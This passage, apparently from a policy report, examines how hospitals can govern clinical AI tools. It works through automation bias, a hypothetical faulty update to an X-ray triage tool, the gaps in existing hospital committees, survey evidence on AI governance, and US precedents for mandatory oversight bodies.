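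The Norwegian trial also has weaknesses. It counted polyps by estimated size rather than laboratory diagnosis, and three of the less experienced endoscopists did 25 or fewer procedures in the last period. The trial could therefore have missed a moderate loss of skill. On present evidence, a hospital should treat loss of skill as a plausible risk worth measuring, for instance by having radiologists read a sample of images without AI each year and comparing the results.

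### Time, digital literacy and the cost of disagreeing

Experiments usually test clinicians in quiet conditions, with no other patients to care for. For *Challenges and Limitations of Human Oversight in Ethical Artificial Intelligence Implementation*, van Voorst (2024) asked people who use algorithms at work about oversight. Her roundtables brought together 121 doctors and nurses with 35 ethicists and software engineers. The roundtables were part of a five-year anthropological project that also studies hospitals in six countries across Europe, the Middle East and East Asia.

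According to a short summary of van Voorst's findings, responsibility for algorithmic decisions was unevenly distributed, and oversight deteriorated where clinicians lacked digital literacy. One participant, a professor of ethical AI, asked why doctors should have to understand an algorithm or answer for its errors when a weather forecaster does not. Doctors have to know more about the tool in advance because they may not get the feedback that forecasters do. A forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but a radiologist may never learn that a patient sent home had a collapsed lung.

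Van Voorst describes a tension between digital literacy and professional strain, because learning to question software takes time that busy staff may not have. Roundtables cannot show how many errors staff miss as a result. In the experiment reported in *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, though the researchers had few cases to judge from. When the bias did occur, time pressure made people follow wrong outputs more closely.

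Disagreeing with the software also takes more work than agreeing. In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon (2026) gives the example of an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst while an AI tool marks it as highly suspicious. Accepting the tool's result could lead to an unnecessary biopsy, but rejecting it means documenting the reasons, reassuring the patient and risking liability if the software is right. A clinician with ten minutes per patient therefore has an incentive to order the biopsy, even if the software explains its result.

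### The missed images at the example hospital

The example hospital's X-ray tool fails to flag 64 urgent images a year. Radiologists read every image, so they can still catch these. If an alert radiologist catches 85% of them and one who relies on the tool catches 50% (both rates are assumed, not measured), the alert radiologist would miss about 10 a year (64 × 0.15) and the other would miss 32.

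This changes the kind of harm. Instead of a delayed reading, the patient gets a wrong report and may go home untreated.

The task is also unusually monotonous. Without the tool, one image in 50 is urgent, but among the 35,344 images the tool leaves unflagged, only about one in 550 is. Radiologists learn from experience that unflagged images are almost always harmless, and because this is true, the habit of assuming it is hard to break. If the breast-screening readers' catch rate of 39% applied here, radiologists would miss 39 urgent findings.

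The tool may still reduce the total number of missed findings. The example also assumes that radiologists would catch 85% of all urgent images without the tool, and that a flag raises this to 95% for the 736 urgent images it marks.

| | Missed among the 736 flagged | Missed among the 64 unflagged | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 110 | 10 | 120 |
| Tool, radiologist relies on it | 37 | 32 | 69 |
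| Tool, radiologist stays alert | 37 | 10 | 46 |

The last total is one lower than the sum of its parts because of rounding. Under these assumptions, even a complacent radiologist with the tool misses far fewer urgent findings than an alert one without it, much as in the Swedish trial. Keeping the radiologist alert would save about 22 more patients a year from a missed finding.

Spending an extra minute on each image to stay alert would take about 667 hours a year (40,000 minutes). If that raised the catch rate from 50% to 85%, each additional urgent finding would take around 30 extra hours. Restricting the extra minute to unflagged images would save little time, because they make up 88% of the total. The extra minute might not raise the catch rate at all, because a tired reader can look at an image for longer without looking more carefully.

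The hospital can replace some of these assumptions with its own figures by testing its radiologists on old images. Langer and colleagues suggest that such tests could also compare designs for oversight. The radiologists could read the images once with the flags visible from the start and once with them hidden until they had recorded a first opinion. If hiding the flags raised the catch rate on unflagged images, the hospital would have a cheaper remedy than giving everyone an extra minute.

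## Deciding whether oversight needs a committee

Better reading conditions may help a radiologist catch an urgent image that the tool failed to flag. But she cannot tell from her own cases whether the tool has begun to miss more of them, and she usually has no power to change it. The case for an oversight committee starts from this gap and rests on four premises:

1. Effective oversight needs knowledge of the tool, time to assess its results, authority to challenge them and a practical means to intervene.
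2. Some failures are visible only across many patients.
3. Judging those failures takes clinical, technical and legal knowledge that no one person holds.
4. The resulting decisions bind several departments.

If all of this is true, hospital staff must do part of the oversight together, though this conclusion does not extend to reviewing single results. They do not strictly need a standing committee, since they can meet whenever a problem comes up, and the AI Act does not require one.

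Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen set out this list of what oversight needs in a 2026 commentary, which Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises. They want hospitals to secure these conditions at every stage from purchase to withdrawal instead of relying on individual vigilance. Their list resembles that of Sterz and colleagues but is more practical, because it includes time, leaves out good intentions, and separates the authority to object from the means to act. For example, a radiologist may have permission to reject the tool's ranking but no way to do so on her screen.

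Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues (2026), in *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, apply similar conditions to one person and one task at a time. A radiologist may have enough knowledge, time and authority to judge a flag, but far too little to judge a software update. Their evidence is thin, consisting of 64 Reddit threads and no observation of AI in use. In a useful counterexample, several contributors described shared oversight that worked because staff without the final say could escalate a problem to someone who had it. An overseer who lacks authority therefore needs a reliable way to escalate problems to either a committee or a single manager who has it.

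### A faulty update at the example hospital

Staff take portable X-rays at the bedside when a patient is too ill to go to the X-ray department. These images are harder to read, and some software performs poorly on them. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* compared two tools at a referral hospital. One detected 72.3% of pleural effusions (fluid around the lung) on standard images but only 44.7% on portable ones. The other tool's figures were 85.6% and 82.6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

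Updates can change performance too. In *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*, a new version was better at detecting signs of tuberculosis, but it gave higher scores overall, so it would raise more false alarms unless users reset the threshold. Updates to the imaging equipment can also affect performance. *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning* tested models for diagnosing breast cancer after such an update and found that two did better and one did worse. Five radiology societies warn in *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology* that hospitals cannot assume a new version's benefits will carry over to their own practice.

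Suppose that 200 of the example hospital's 800 urgent images a year are portable, and the provider issues an update that performs slightly better on standard images but much worse on portable ones.

| | Urgent images a year | Unflagged before the update | Unflagged after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portable | 200 | 16 (8%) | 52 (26%) |
| Standard | 600 | 48 (8%) | 36 (6%) |
| Total | 800 | 64 (8%) | 88 (11%) |

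If 12 radiologists share the work equally, each will come across about four unflagged urgent portable images a year instead of one, and few would notice the increase. However, a radiologist can judge how much the delay matters. A collapsed lung in a patient on a ventilator can become life-threatening very quickly, so an hour in the queue may do that patient more harm than it would a patient who walked into the department.

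A data scientist can find the pattern, but only by separating portable from standard images, because overall sensitivity has fallen only from 92% to 89%. In three months the hospital would have about 50 urgent portable images. The tool would leave four of them unflagged at the old rate and 13 at the new rate. An alarm set at nine or more unflagged images would detect the fault 93% of the time and go off falsely in about 2% of quarters. This assumes that radiologists eventually find every urgent image. If they miss some of the unflagged ones, the fault will look smaller than it is.

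Staff reports of problems would be a poor substitute for these counts. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that reporting rates for medical devices are typically low, and recommends monitoring different patient groups and auditing random samples.

The hospital's lawyer can check whether the instructions for use cover portable images, whether the contract lets the hospital reverse the update, and whether changing the threshold would take the tool outside its intended use. She also knows that the AI Act's duty to suspend a tool that may present a risk applies from August 2028. But to judge whether an 18-point fall in sensitivity creates such a risk, she needs the radiologist's view of the harm and the data scientist's view of how reliable the figures are.

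The three also need each other to choose a remedy. Switching the tool off for portable images would leave all 200 urgent ones waiting in order of arrival, including the 148 that the updated tool still moves to the front. Returning to the old version would reduce the unflagged total from 88 to 64, if the company still supports it. A lower threshold for portable images would catch some of the missed ones but add false alarms. The radiologist can compare the delays, the data scientist can estimate the effect of each option, and the lawyer can rule out any that breach the contract or the instructions.

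Whichever option they choose will change work in intensive care, the emergency department, radiology and IT. The head of radiology would not normally have the authority to decide for all four.

The weakest premise is that no one person has the necessary knowledge, which is true in most hospitals but not necessarily in all. *Train clinical AI to reason like a team of doctors* (Banerji, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) notes that few people can interpret several kinds of specialist medical data, such as scans and tissue samples, which is why hospitals manage complex cancers through multidisciplinary meetings. But some doctors train in data science, and Banerji and colleagues want institutions to create careers for people who can connect fields. A hospital that employs such a doctor could manage with a smaller group, but it would still need legal advice, holiday cover and someone who could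 notice the doctor's mistakes.

### Responsibility, speed and the bedside

Joint work can make it unclear who is responsible for what. If the radiologist assumes that the data scientist is monitoring the update, and the data scientist assumes that the provider tested it, nobody checks the portable images. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* calls this an accountability gap and says that responsibility should be "shared but not diluted". A committee can avoid the gap only if it names one person to carry out each decision and sets a date. A hospital without a committee faces the same risk, since the provider, the IT department and the clinicians already share the work and may never have agreed who does what.

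Committees are also slow. The faulty update leaves two more urgent images unflagged each month, so a committee that meets quarterly could easily leave several more patients waiting. The committee can prevent this delay by deciding in advance how to respond. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends warning and stop thresholds, temporary suspension when safety is threatened, and a plan for returning to the previous version. *From model failure to system harm* also proposes preset responses, such as adjusting the threshold or narrowing the tool's use. The committee could adopt the nine-in-50 rule and authorise a named radiologist to act on it the same day.

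In this example, however, most of the delay comes from collecting three months of data. The hospital would find the fault much sooner by running the new version on last year's 200 urgent portable images before installing it. This requires a standing rule about updates, which a group convened only after a problem cannot provide.

The objection that a committee cannot help at the bedside is correct. Its members will not be in the room when a doctor decides whether to trust a result, and the experiments on automation bias do not suggest that a committee makes that decision easier. It can still improve the conditions in which clinicians decide, for example by protecting reading time or hiding the AI's flags until the radiologist has recorded an opinion.

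### Cost and the limits of local governance

Large American hospital systems have told I. Glenn Cohen, a professor of health law at Harvard, that vetting a complex new algorithm and its implementation can cost $300,000 to $500,000. He says in the Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* (2026) that many hospitals cannot afford this, and that patients' access to useful AI could depend on living near a large academic centre. He also thinks it is wasteful for many hospitals to repeat the same evaluation without sharing what they learn.

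A single officer who wanted the same evidence would also have to pay these evaluation costs. The committee itself mostly takes up its members' time. Eight members each spending four hours a month would use 384 hours a year, compared with 667 hours for giving radiologists one extra minute per image. A large hospital can spare that much time for a committee, but a small one may not have eight suitable people.

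W. Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, supports local governance of medical AI but doubts that most hospitals can provide it. His *Distributed Governance of Medical AI* (2022) argues that national regulators cannot oversee these tools alone, because they never review many of them and because a tool that works in one hospital may fail in another. A model that reads retinal photographs from a standard camera might work almost anywhere, but sepsis predictors have been hard to transfer because hospitals differ in their patients, treatment habits and record-keeping. Yet Price calls it "a recipe for failure" to expect every site to create its own governance.

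Price's examples show why. Michigan's committee included doctors, nurses, pathologists, researchers and IT staff, most of whom did the work on top of other jobs. It ran new models in the background for at least six months before deciding whether to use them. New York University's medical centre gave the work to an in-house team. Duke combined a specialist unit with clinical leaders and required each model to pass a series of tests. All three are wealthy academic centres, and Price based the accounts of Michigan and Duke on interviews from 2021, so those two centres' arrangements may have changed.

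Leaving oversight to clinicians does not solve the problem. Price (2025) argues in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* that doctors are poorly prepared for the governance work that central and local bodies leave to them. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, he wants hospitals to give clinicians clear and limited oversight roles for now, and regulators to test in the longer term whether tools work with minimal supervision. Experts would then audit random samples. He told Michigan Law that a tool designed to do an ophthalmologist's job loses its value if an ophthalmologist has to check every answer.

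Price's long-term plan would reduce the review of outputs but make supervision of the system more important, because someone would have to choose the samples, judge the errors and withdraw a tool that failed. His argument therefore supports joint oversight, but it also casts doubt on whether each hospital should do all of it alone.

### Whether a committee protects patients or the hospital

A committee can produce minutes, policies and approvals that help a hospital defend itself without making any patient safer. Having one is little proof of effective oversight. *Implementing AI in Academic Medicine* cites a 2025 survey in which 84% of US health systems had an AI steering committee but only 10% kept an automated inventory of their tools.

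Dias Costa, Correia and Nunes (2026), in *Clinical AI requires living oversight*, similarly argue that European law relies too heavily on certificates and documents, and so protects institutions more than individuals. In their view, every party records its compliance but none is accountable for the result. They propose "living oversight", meaning continuous human supervision while a tool is in use, with responsibility shared among developers, clinicians, institutions and regulators. It would include audits after installation, consent that patients can revisit, and enforceable redress, possibly through compensation schemes that do not require proof of fault.

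Their criticism gives too little weight to Article 26, which will require hospitals to monitor high-risk systems in use. They are right that a duty to monitor does not establish who is responsible when a patient is harmed. Living oversight also does not specify who in a hospital should do the continuous work. It is a reason to prefer any arrangement whose members keep reviewing results and can act on them over a committee that only approves purchases.

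Openness partly addresses the worry about self-protection. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* proposes that patients and clinicians should be able to find out who remains answerable for an important AI-assisted decision, ask a person to reconsider it, and obtain a remedy for avoidable harm. A hospital could publish its committee's decisions with the name of the person responsible for each. But the members would still work for the hospital and might hesitate to suspend a tool that saves it money.

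In a Lancet article of June 2026, Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues propose a more radical solution, "community-owned governance with authority to suspend harmful systems" (abstract reproduced in Pakenham-Walsh, 2026, *Who's really in the loop?*). They argue that AI can amplify existing inequities, that clinicians lack the time to question it, and that a single, supposedly neutral reviewer will miss harms to people who are disadvantaged in more than one way. They also want to shift liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools.

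The case for community power is strongest where the hospital gains from a tool and a small group of patients bears its errors. Those patients have no reason to tolerate the errors for the sake of shorter queues. But a community body would still lack the evidence it needs. If a minority group had ten urgent portable images a year, the faulty update would raise the expected number left unflagged from about one to between two and three, too small a change to distinguish from chance. Suspending the tool would also delay the reading of urgent images, because even the faulty version moves 712 of them a year to the front of the queue.

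It is also unclear who would choose the community's representatives, and the hospital would keep its legal duties whatever powers the representatives had. A more workable version would give patient members of a hospital committee the right to see results by patient group and to force a review within days. This falls short of what Abulibdeh and colleagues want, because the hospital would still control the process.

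### Alternatives to a committee

When one officer is in charge, responsibility is clear, staff and patients know whom to contact, and the officer can suspend a tool without calling a meeting. But she needs advice from a radiologist, a data scientist and a lawyer about the faulty update, and nothing guarantees that she will ask for it or listen to it. This is probably still the best arrangement for a small hospital with one or two tools, provided it has agreed in advance who will advise her.

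A clinical AI department has more time and technical skill than a committee of volunteers. New York University's team, for example, included researchers and clinical staff. It also developed, deployed and evaluated models, so it was partly assessing its own work. Price thinks only the best-resourced institutions can set up such a department. Where one exists, the committee can ask it for evidence but make the decisions itself.

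A shared regional service could spread the cost, which Cohen puts at half a million dollars, over many hospitals and pool their data. Ten hospitals like the example hospital would collect 50 urgent portable images in about nine days, so they could detect a fault common to all of them far sooner than any one could alone. Pooling would also help with small patient groups. But if a fault came from one hospital's ageing portable machine, good results elsewhere could hide it unless the service also analysed each site separately. Price mentions OCHIN, an American organisation that vets AI products for its members and connects the products to members' record systems. Each hospital would usually still make the final decision to suspend a tool.

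Stronger duties on providers would put more of the burden on those who can correct the software. Toro-Tobon and colleagues object that the "clinician in the loop" model shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* notes that an endoscopist cannot inspect the training data or modify an update, and makes developers responsible for validating updates. It would be reasonable to require the X-ray company to report results on portable images before releasing a new version.

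But a provider rarely knows what happened to a hospital's patients, and it has a commercial interest in keeping its tool in use. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* is a case study of prostate MRI software that sends uncertain scans to a radiologist. It concludes that such a tool also needs stricter local monitoring tailored to the hospital's workflow.

| Arrangement | Main strength | Main weakness | Best suited to |
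|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight committee | Combines knowledge and can bind several departments | Slow between meetings | Hospitals whose tools affect several departments |
| One accountable officer | Acts quickly and is easy to identify | Lacks part of the knowledge | Small hospitals with one or two tools |
| Clinical AI department | Has time and technical skill | Expensive, and may assess its own work | Large centres that build models |
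| Shared regional service | Spreads costs and pools data | May overlook local faults | Hospitals that use the same tools |
| Stronger provider duties | The provider can correct the software | The provider lacks local results | All hospitals, alongside local oversight |

### When a committee is worth having

A standing committee is worth having when decisions about a hospital's AI tools regularly require several kinds of knowledge and bind more than one department. The committee also needs performance data and the power to restrict or suspend a tool. Without that power, a department head could ignore its decisions. A single officer with both the data and the power would protect patients better than a committee without them.

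With only its X-ray tool, the example hospital is a borderline case. Three people meeting when needed could deal with one faulty update, but somebody has to notice the fault before calling the meeting. The provider will also issue more updates, and the images come from all over the hospital. A small standing committee that buys its technical evaluation from a regional service therefore seems sensible. If the hospital added a sepsis tool, which affects nurses, ward doctors, the laboratory and IT, it would clearly need a standing committee.

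Even then, the hospital would need named overseers for each tool. The AI Act requires the hospital to assign oversight to people, and a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, *The EU AI Act*, specifies that they must have the authority and technical means to adapt or deactivate the system. The committee also depends on them for information that the monthly figures don't contain. If the radiologist on duty on a Saturday night finds two collapsed lungs within an hour on portable images that the tool didn't flag, she should be able to switch off the ranking of portable images at once, even if the committee later concludes from the data that it should be turned back on.

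## Checking existing hospital committees against the work

The example hospital already has committees and officers for research, medicines, equipment, safety, data and purchasing, and most of them could claim responsibility for part of the X-ray tool. Before adding another committee, the hospital's managers should check how much of the oversight these bodies already do. They usually do less than one would expect from so many bodies, because each looks at one aspect of a tool, often only once, and none normally measures whether the tool still finds urgent images.

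Overseeing an AI tool involves seven tasks: approving it, validating it locally, naming its overseers, monitoring its performance, stopping it when necessary, investigating errors and informing patients. Committee remits differ between hospitals and countries, but the usual division of labour leaves much of this work undone.

### Bodies that act before a tool is in use

A *research ethics committee* protects people who take part in studies. Researchers must apply to it before they start, and it can refuse or demand changes. If the example hospital ran a trial of its X-ray tool, the committee would examine the consent form and the risks to patients. Its involvement would end with the trial, which may be when the hospital starts using the tool on everyone. The committee normally has no say when a hospital buys a certified tool for routine care.

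The *procurement* department compares offers and negotiates the contract. It has most influence before the hospital signs, when it can insist on evidence and on advance notice of updates. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), an article in the medical journal JAMA about the Joint Commission's voluntary guidance, advises hospitals to ask vendors for data on bias and for *model cards*, short summaries of a model's training and performance. Buyers can collect these documents but seldom have the clinical knowledge to judge them, and after signing, their work largely stops until the contract is due for renewal.

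European data protection law requires public bodies, and organisations that process health data on a large scale, to appoint a *data protection officer*. The officer advises on impact assessments, checks compliance with data protection law and deals with the supervisory authority. The hospital may not tell the officer how to do this work or assign other duties that create a conflict of interest. A person who helps decide why and how a tool processes patient data can't independently check that decision, so the officer can advise an oversight committee but should not run it. The officer also has no power to stop a tool. Even if the X-ray tool complied fully with data protection law, it could still miss a quarter of urgent portable images.

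### Bodies that act while a tool is in use

The *drugs and therapeutics committee* decides which medicines the hospital stocks and which patients may have them. Its doctors and pharmacists review the evidence on a new drug, look at how wards use it, and can restrict or remove it if problems appear. The committee is the closest existing model for AI oversight, because its decisions bind every department and its work continues after approval. But its members rarely know how to test software, and they are used to products that stay the same, whereas an update can change the X-ray tool.

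*Clinical engineers*, sometimes under a medical device group, keep the equipment register, check devices before first use and act on manufacturers' safety notices. They can take a faulty infusion pump out of service immediately. With software, they typically check that it installs correctly, connects to the right systems and displays its results. These checks would not show that an imaging tool misses more collapsed lungs on the hospital's own machines than elsewhere.

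*IT security* staff protect the hospital's systems from attack and data loss. They review software before it connects to the network and can disconnect a compromised system within minutes, so they may have the only practical way to switch off the X-ray tool. They would do this if they found malware, but a fall in the tool's sensitivity would not trigger their alarms, and they would need a clinician to tell them whether disconnecting it was safe.

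### Bodies that wait for a problem or a request

The *quality and patient safety committee* collects incident reports, investigates serious harm and follows up its recommendations. It covers the whole hospital and understands how errors happen, but it depends on somebody noticing them. The faulty update described earlier raised unflagged urgent portable images from 16 to 52 a year. If staff reported one in ten of these (an assumed rate), the committee would receive about five reports a year instead of two. Three extra reports spread across several wards would look like chance, and some might describe only a late reading without mentioning the software.

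The *clinical ethics committee* helps staff, patients and families with hard decisions, such as whether to continue life support. It usually meets on request and only advises. It could help the hospital decide what to tell patients about the X-ray tool, but it would have no reason to see the tool's results.

| Body | Approve | Validate locally | Name overseers | Monitor | Stop | Investigate | Inform patients |
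|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research ethics committee | Studies only | No | No | Studies only | Studies only | No | Studies only |
| Procurement | Contract only | No | No | No | Only through the contract | No | No |
| Data protection officer | Advises | No | No | Data protection only | Advises | Data breaches | Advises on privacy notices |
| Drugs and therapeutics committee | Medicines only | No | No | Medicines only | Medicines only | Medicines only | No |
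| Clinical engineering or device group | Technical acceptance | Technical checks only | No | Faults and safety notices | Unsafe devices | Technical faults | No |
| IT security | Security only | No | No | Security only | Security threats | Security incidents | No |
| Quality and patient safety committee | No | No | No | Reported incidents | Recommends | Yes | After harm |
| Clinical ethics committee | Advises | No | No | No | No | Advises on cases | Advises |

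None of the bodies in the table names overseers, although the AI Act will require hospitals to assign them. Almost none covers local validation. Most do some monitoring, but none tracks whether the tool's results are right.

### Why the gaps recur

Much of the review happens too early. Procurement's involvement ends once the hospital has signed, and the research ethics committee's ends with the study. Device law doesn't make up for this, because a certificate shows that a product met the law's requirements but is little evidence of how it will perform in a particular hospital. *From scanner to scalpel*, an article on AI in radiology and neurosurgery, describes a gap between authorising a product and being ready to use it locally. It adds that in many health systems, individual organisations make the key decisions on validation, safety and oversight.

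The relevant knowledge is also scattered. Dealing with the faulty update took a radiologist, a data scientist and a lawyer, and no existing body would normally bring the three together. Many hospitals have not settled which department is responsible. In a late 2025 survey of 182 American hospital leaders by the market research firm Black Book Research, 33% said that unclear ownership between IT, quality and compliance was slowing their work on AI governance (*U.S. Hospitals Underfund AI Governance as Adoption Accelerates*).

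Switching a tool off is awkward for a similar reason. At the example hospital, the radiologists would have the clinical grounds for stopping it, but IT staff control the server. Unless the hospital has decided in advance who may order a shutdown, a radiologist who calls IT on a Saturday night may well be told that the request needs a manager's approval.

The hardest gap to close concerns AI that arrives inside software the hospital already owns. For example, a vendor might add a sepsis score to the electronic patient record in a routine update. Procurement sees no new purchase, the engineers see no new equipment, and IT security approved the record system years ago, so nobody starts a review. *Implementing AI in Academic Medicine* reports that Epic, a large American supplier of record systems, has built AI into clinical work at thousands of hospitals, most of which never had to decide to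 buy it.

This route is common. In 2023, 65% of American hospitals used predictive models, and 79% of those used models from the developer of their record system, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers*. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* summarises a 2024 survey of 2,174 hospitals in which 31.5% already used generative AI built into the record system and another 24.7% planned to within a year.

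Hospitals also seem less likely to test AI that comes from their health record vendor, even though they know less about how it was made. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that local testing was more common at hospitals that built their own models than at those relying on the vendor's. Part of the difference may reflect money and staff, since hospitals with higher margins also tested more.

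A hospital can start to close this gap with a register it already keeps. East Lancashire Hospitals NHS Trust, which runs public hospitals in England, has neither an AI ethics committee nor a separate register of algorithms. According to its *What AI systems the trust is using/piloting, what for and from when?*, an AI steering group considers ethical use, and the trust marks systems that contain AI in its ordinary systems register. Using the register this way works only if someone reads the notes that come with each update and changes the entry.

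### What surveys show about American hospitals

The figures quoted earlier, that 84% of American health systems had an AI committee but only 10% had an automated inventory, come from a small survey. Censinet's *AI Adoption Survey Reveals Healthcare's Governance Gap And Drive Toward Agentic Usage* (2025), the original release, reports answers from 51 healthcare organisations. The survey came from the CHIME Foundation, an association of health IT companies and service firms, and Censinet sells risk-management software to hospitals. Even if the 51 had been a random sample, the true share with a committee could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 92%.

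The 10% were five organisations that used automated monitoring to detect AI in their products. Such monitoring differs somewhat from an inventory, which a hospital can keep by hand. About half of the organisations relied on informal discovery and about half on vendors' release notes, so some probably had lists, though perhaps incomplete ones.

In the same survey, only 59% of the organisations (about 30 of 51) had a formal, documented process that required approval before anyone put AI into use. About 43 had a committee, so at least 13 had a committee but no such process. In those organisations, a department could start using a tool before the committee knew about it.

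Better evidence comes from the American Hospital Association's annual technology survey, which has federal funding. *Hospital use of AI tools analyzed for accuracy and biases*, from the University of Minnesota, describes its researchers' analysis of responses from 2,425 hospitals to the 2023 edition. Of the hospitals that used predictive models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias, Healthcare Innovation reports. A hospital that tests only for accuracy could miss a fault that affects one group of patients.

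The 2024 edition shows some progress. Among hospitals using predictive AI, 71% tested most or all of their models for accuracy, 57% did so for bias, and 66% named a dedicated AI committee or task force as responsible for evaluation. Since 71% of all hospitals used predictive AI, about 47% of all hospitals used it and named such a committee, well below the 84% in the smaller survey. The 47% leaves out any hospitals that may have had a committee but no predictive AI. The smaller survey also probably drew on better-resourced organisations.

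Hospitals report these figures themselves, usually through their head of IT. A respondent who counts one test at installation as "evaluation" gives the same answer as one whose hospital checks results every month.

Survey results also depend heavily on the question. *AI adoption is outpacing health system governance* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2025) reports a survey of 233 American health systems in the second quarter of 2025, in which 88% used AI but only 17% had both a mature governance structure and a fully formed AI strategy. An association of hospital finance managers and a market research firm sponsored the survey. The Black Book survey asked about working rules, which are much rarer than committees. In it, 29% of leaders said their hospitals had put in place and enforced policies on model inventories and sign-offs, and 48% were still drafting them.

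### The thinner European evidence

European data are far weaker. The compliance guide *The EU AI Act* cites an EU study in which 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act, but that figure rests on only six people. The detailed results of the study, the European Commission's *Study on the deployment of AI in healthcare* (2025), give the number as 6 out of 25 and print it as 23%, although the correct percentage is 24%.

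Consultants ran the study's survey for the Commission in mid-2024, soon after the AI Act became final. They contacted 307 hospital representatives directly and received 35 usable or partly usable responses, four of them from outside the EU. Hospitals that already use AI were probably more likely to reply. The survey also predates the 2026 amendment, so it provides little evidence of how ready hospitals are now for duties that start in August 2028.

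Its other answers support the same conclusion as the American ones. Of the 21 representatives who answered a question about compliance, 13 said their hospital had a dedicated team for regulatory oversight of AI. Only 8 of 23 said their hospital monitored AI after deployment. Both groups are very small and may not consist of the same people, but the difference fits the table above, in which many bodies check documents and none checks results.

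Some hospitals in the European Commission study go much further. One in the United States records the inputs and outputs of every AI "transaction", sets performance thresholds and shares the results with the developer. A hospital in Portugal collects data after deployment to judge whether its tools remain effective. These accounts of good practice come from individual hospital representatives, so they cannot show how common such practice is.

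There is little other evidence on how individual hospitals supervise their AI tools. The WHO Regional Office for Europe's *Artificial intelligence is reshaping health systems* (2026) examines how ready EU countries are for AI. A newer European Commission survey, open to healthcare providers until 26 June 2026, may provide better evidence.

### Committees that American law already requires

Two earlier American laws that required hospitals to create specialist bodies are much more precise than the AI Act.

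The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses hospitals to treat patients with radioactive material. Section 35.24 of its medical rules, as adopted in 2002, requires a radiation safety committee when a licence covers two or more types of higher-risk treatment, such as radioactive iodine for thyroid cancer and sources implanted in a tumour. The committee must include an authorised user for each type of treatment, the hospital's radiation safety officer, someone from the nursing service, and a manager who is neither an authorised user nor the safety officer. The hospital may add other members.

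A hospital with only one such type of treatment doesn't need the committee, but it still needs the officer. The rule requires the hospital to give this officer enough authority, time and resources to identify problems, start corrective action, stop unsafe operations and check that the correction was made. A similar arrangement suits AI, with one named person in every hospital who can act at once and a committee required only when the work spans several specialities.

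The analogy has limits. Radiation safety staff can measure a dose and compare it with a legal limit, but no regulation sets how many collapsed lungs an X-ray tool may miss. The radiation regulator can also pressure the hospital strongly, because the hospital needs its licence to keep treating patients.

*Institutional review boards* are the American form of research ethics committee. Congress made them compulsory for much federally funded research in 1974, after the press revealed that government doctors had left Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, untreated for syphilis for decades. Federal rules (45 CFR 46) require at least five members of varied backgrounds, including a scientist, a non-scientist and a person with no other connection to the institution. Members with a conflicting interest may answer questions about a study but may not help review it. The board can suspend research that causes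 unexpected serious harm.

These membership rules would help AI committees judge tools impartially. An outside member has less reason to protect a tool that saves the hospital money, and the conflict rule would keep the doctor who championed a product from voting on it. Hospitals do not seem to be adopting such safeguards on their own. In the Censinet survey, only 25% of AI committees included an ethics specialist, while 63% included the head of IT.

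But membership rules can't guarantee a competent review. In 2009, the US Government Accountability Office submitted an invented study of a surgical product to three commercial review boards; two rejected it and one approved it. Brazil's AI commissions have so few membership rules that nobody could tell from the rules alone whether a commission is fit for the job.

### Extending a committee or creating one

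The main argument for extending an existing body is that hospitals already know how to manage clinical risk. Divakaran (2026), in *Clinically Aligned AI Governance*, proposes building AI oversight into their existing structures. Executives and clinical leaders would decide why and under what conditions to use AI. Patient safety, quality and research staff would turn those decisions into working controls, and internal auditors would check the controls. Divakaran warns that if a separate group manages AI, the people who investigate incidents may never see the risks that algorithms create.

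The warning is sound because a separate AI committee might keep records where the safety committee's investigators never look. If a patient deteriorates while an unflagged X-ray waits in the queue, the safety committee will probably investigate the delay, and its investigators will need to know that the software ranked the image. *The EU AI Act* takes a similar approach to Divakaran's. Its expert panel assigns the Act's duties to a hospital's IT, legal, clinical and ethics departments.

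Limited staffing is another reason to extend an existing committee rather than create a new one. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a systematic review, concludes that most hospitals lack the infrastructure, trained people and willingness to supervise AI continually. A new committee would not give a hospital more data scientists, so it would compete for the same few people who already sit on the others.

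But dividing the work among existing bodies can leave the same gaps it was meant to close. In the American Hospital Association's 2024 survey, 74% of hospitals using predictive AI said that more than one body was accountable for evaluating it. Those bodies might each check the AI independently, or each might rely on another to do it. Existing committees also have full agendas. A quality committee with a dozen serious incidents to discuss may postpone reviewing the X-ray tool's figures month after month because nobody has complained about them.

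Published frameworks often recommend a dedicated committee. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, a review of such frameworks, reports that at least two of the reviewed articles support a committee that includes data scientists, developers, clinicians, ethical and legal experts, and patients. Agreement among frameworks is modest evidence, because their writers tend to draw on each other's work. Evaluations of arrangements already in use are still at an early stage. *Expert Evaluation of an AI Governance and Ethics Framework* (Apfelbacher, Christoforaki and colleagues, 2026) assessed one university hospital's framework using expert feedback, which can reveal unclear procedures but not whether patients are safer.

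The choice should therefore depend on what a particular committee could take on. It would need a mandate that continues after purchase, regular performance data, someone who can interpret them, and authority to restrict a tool in every department that uses it, none of which it gains just by adding "artificial intelligence" to its terms of reference.

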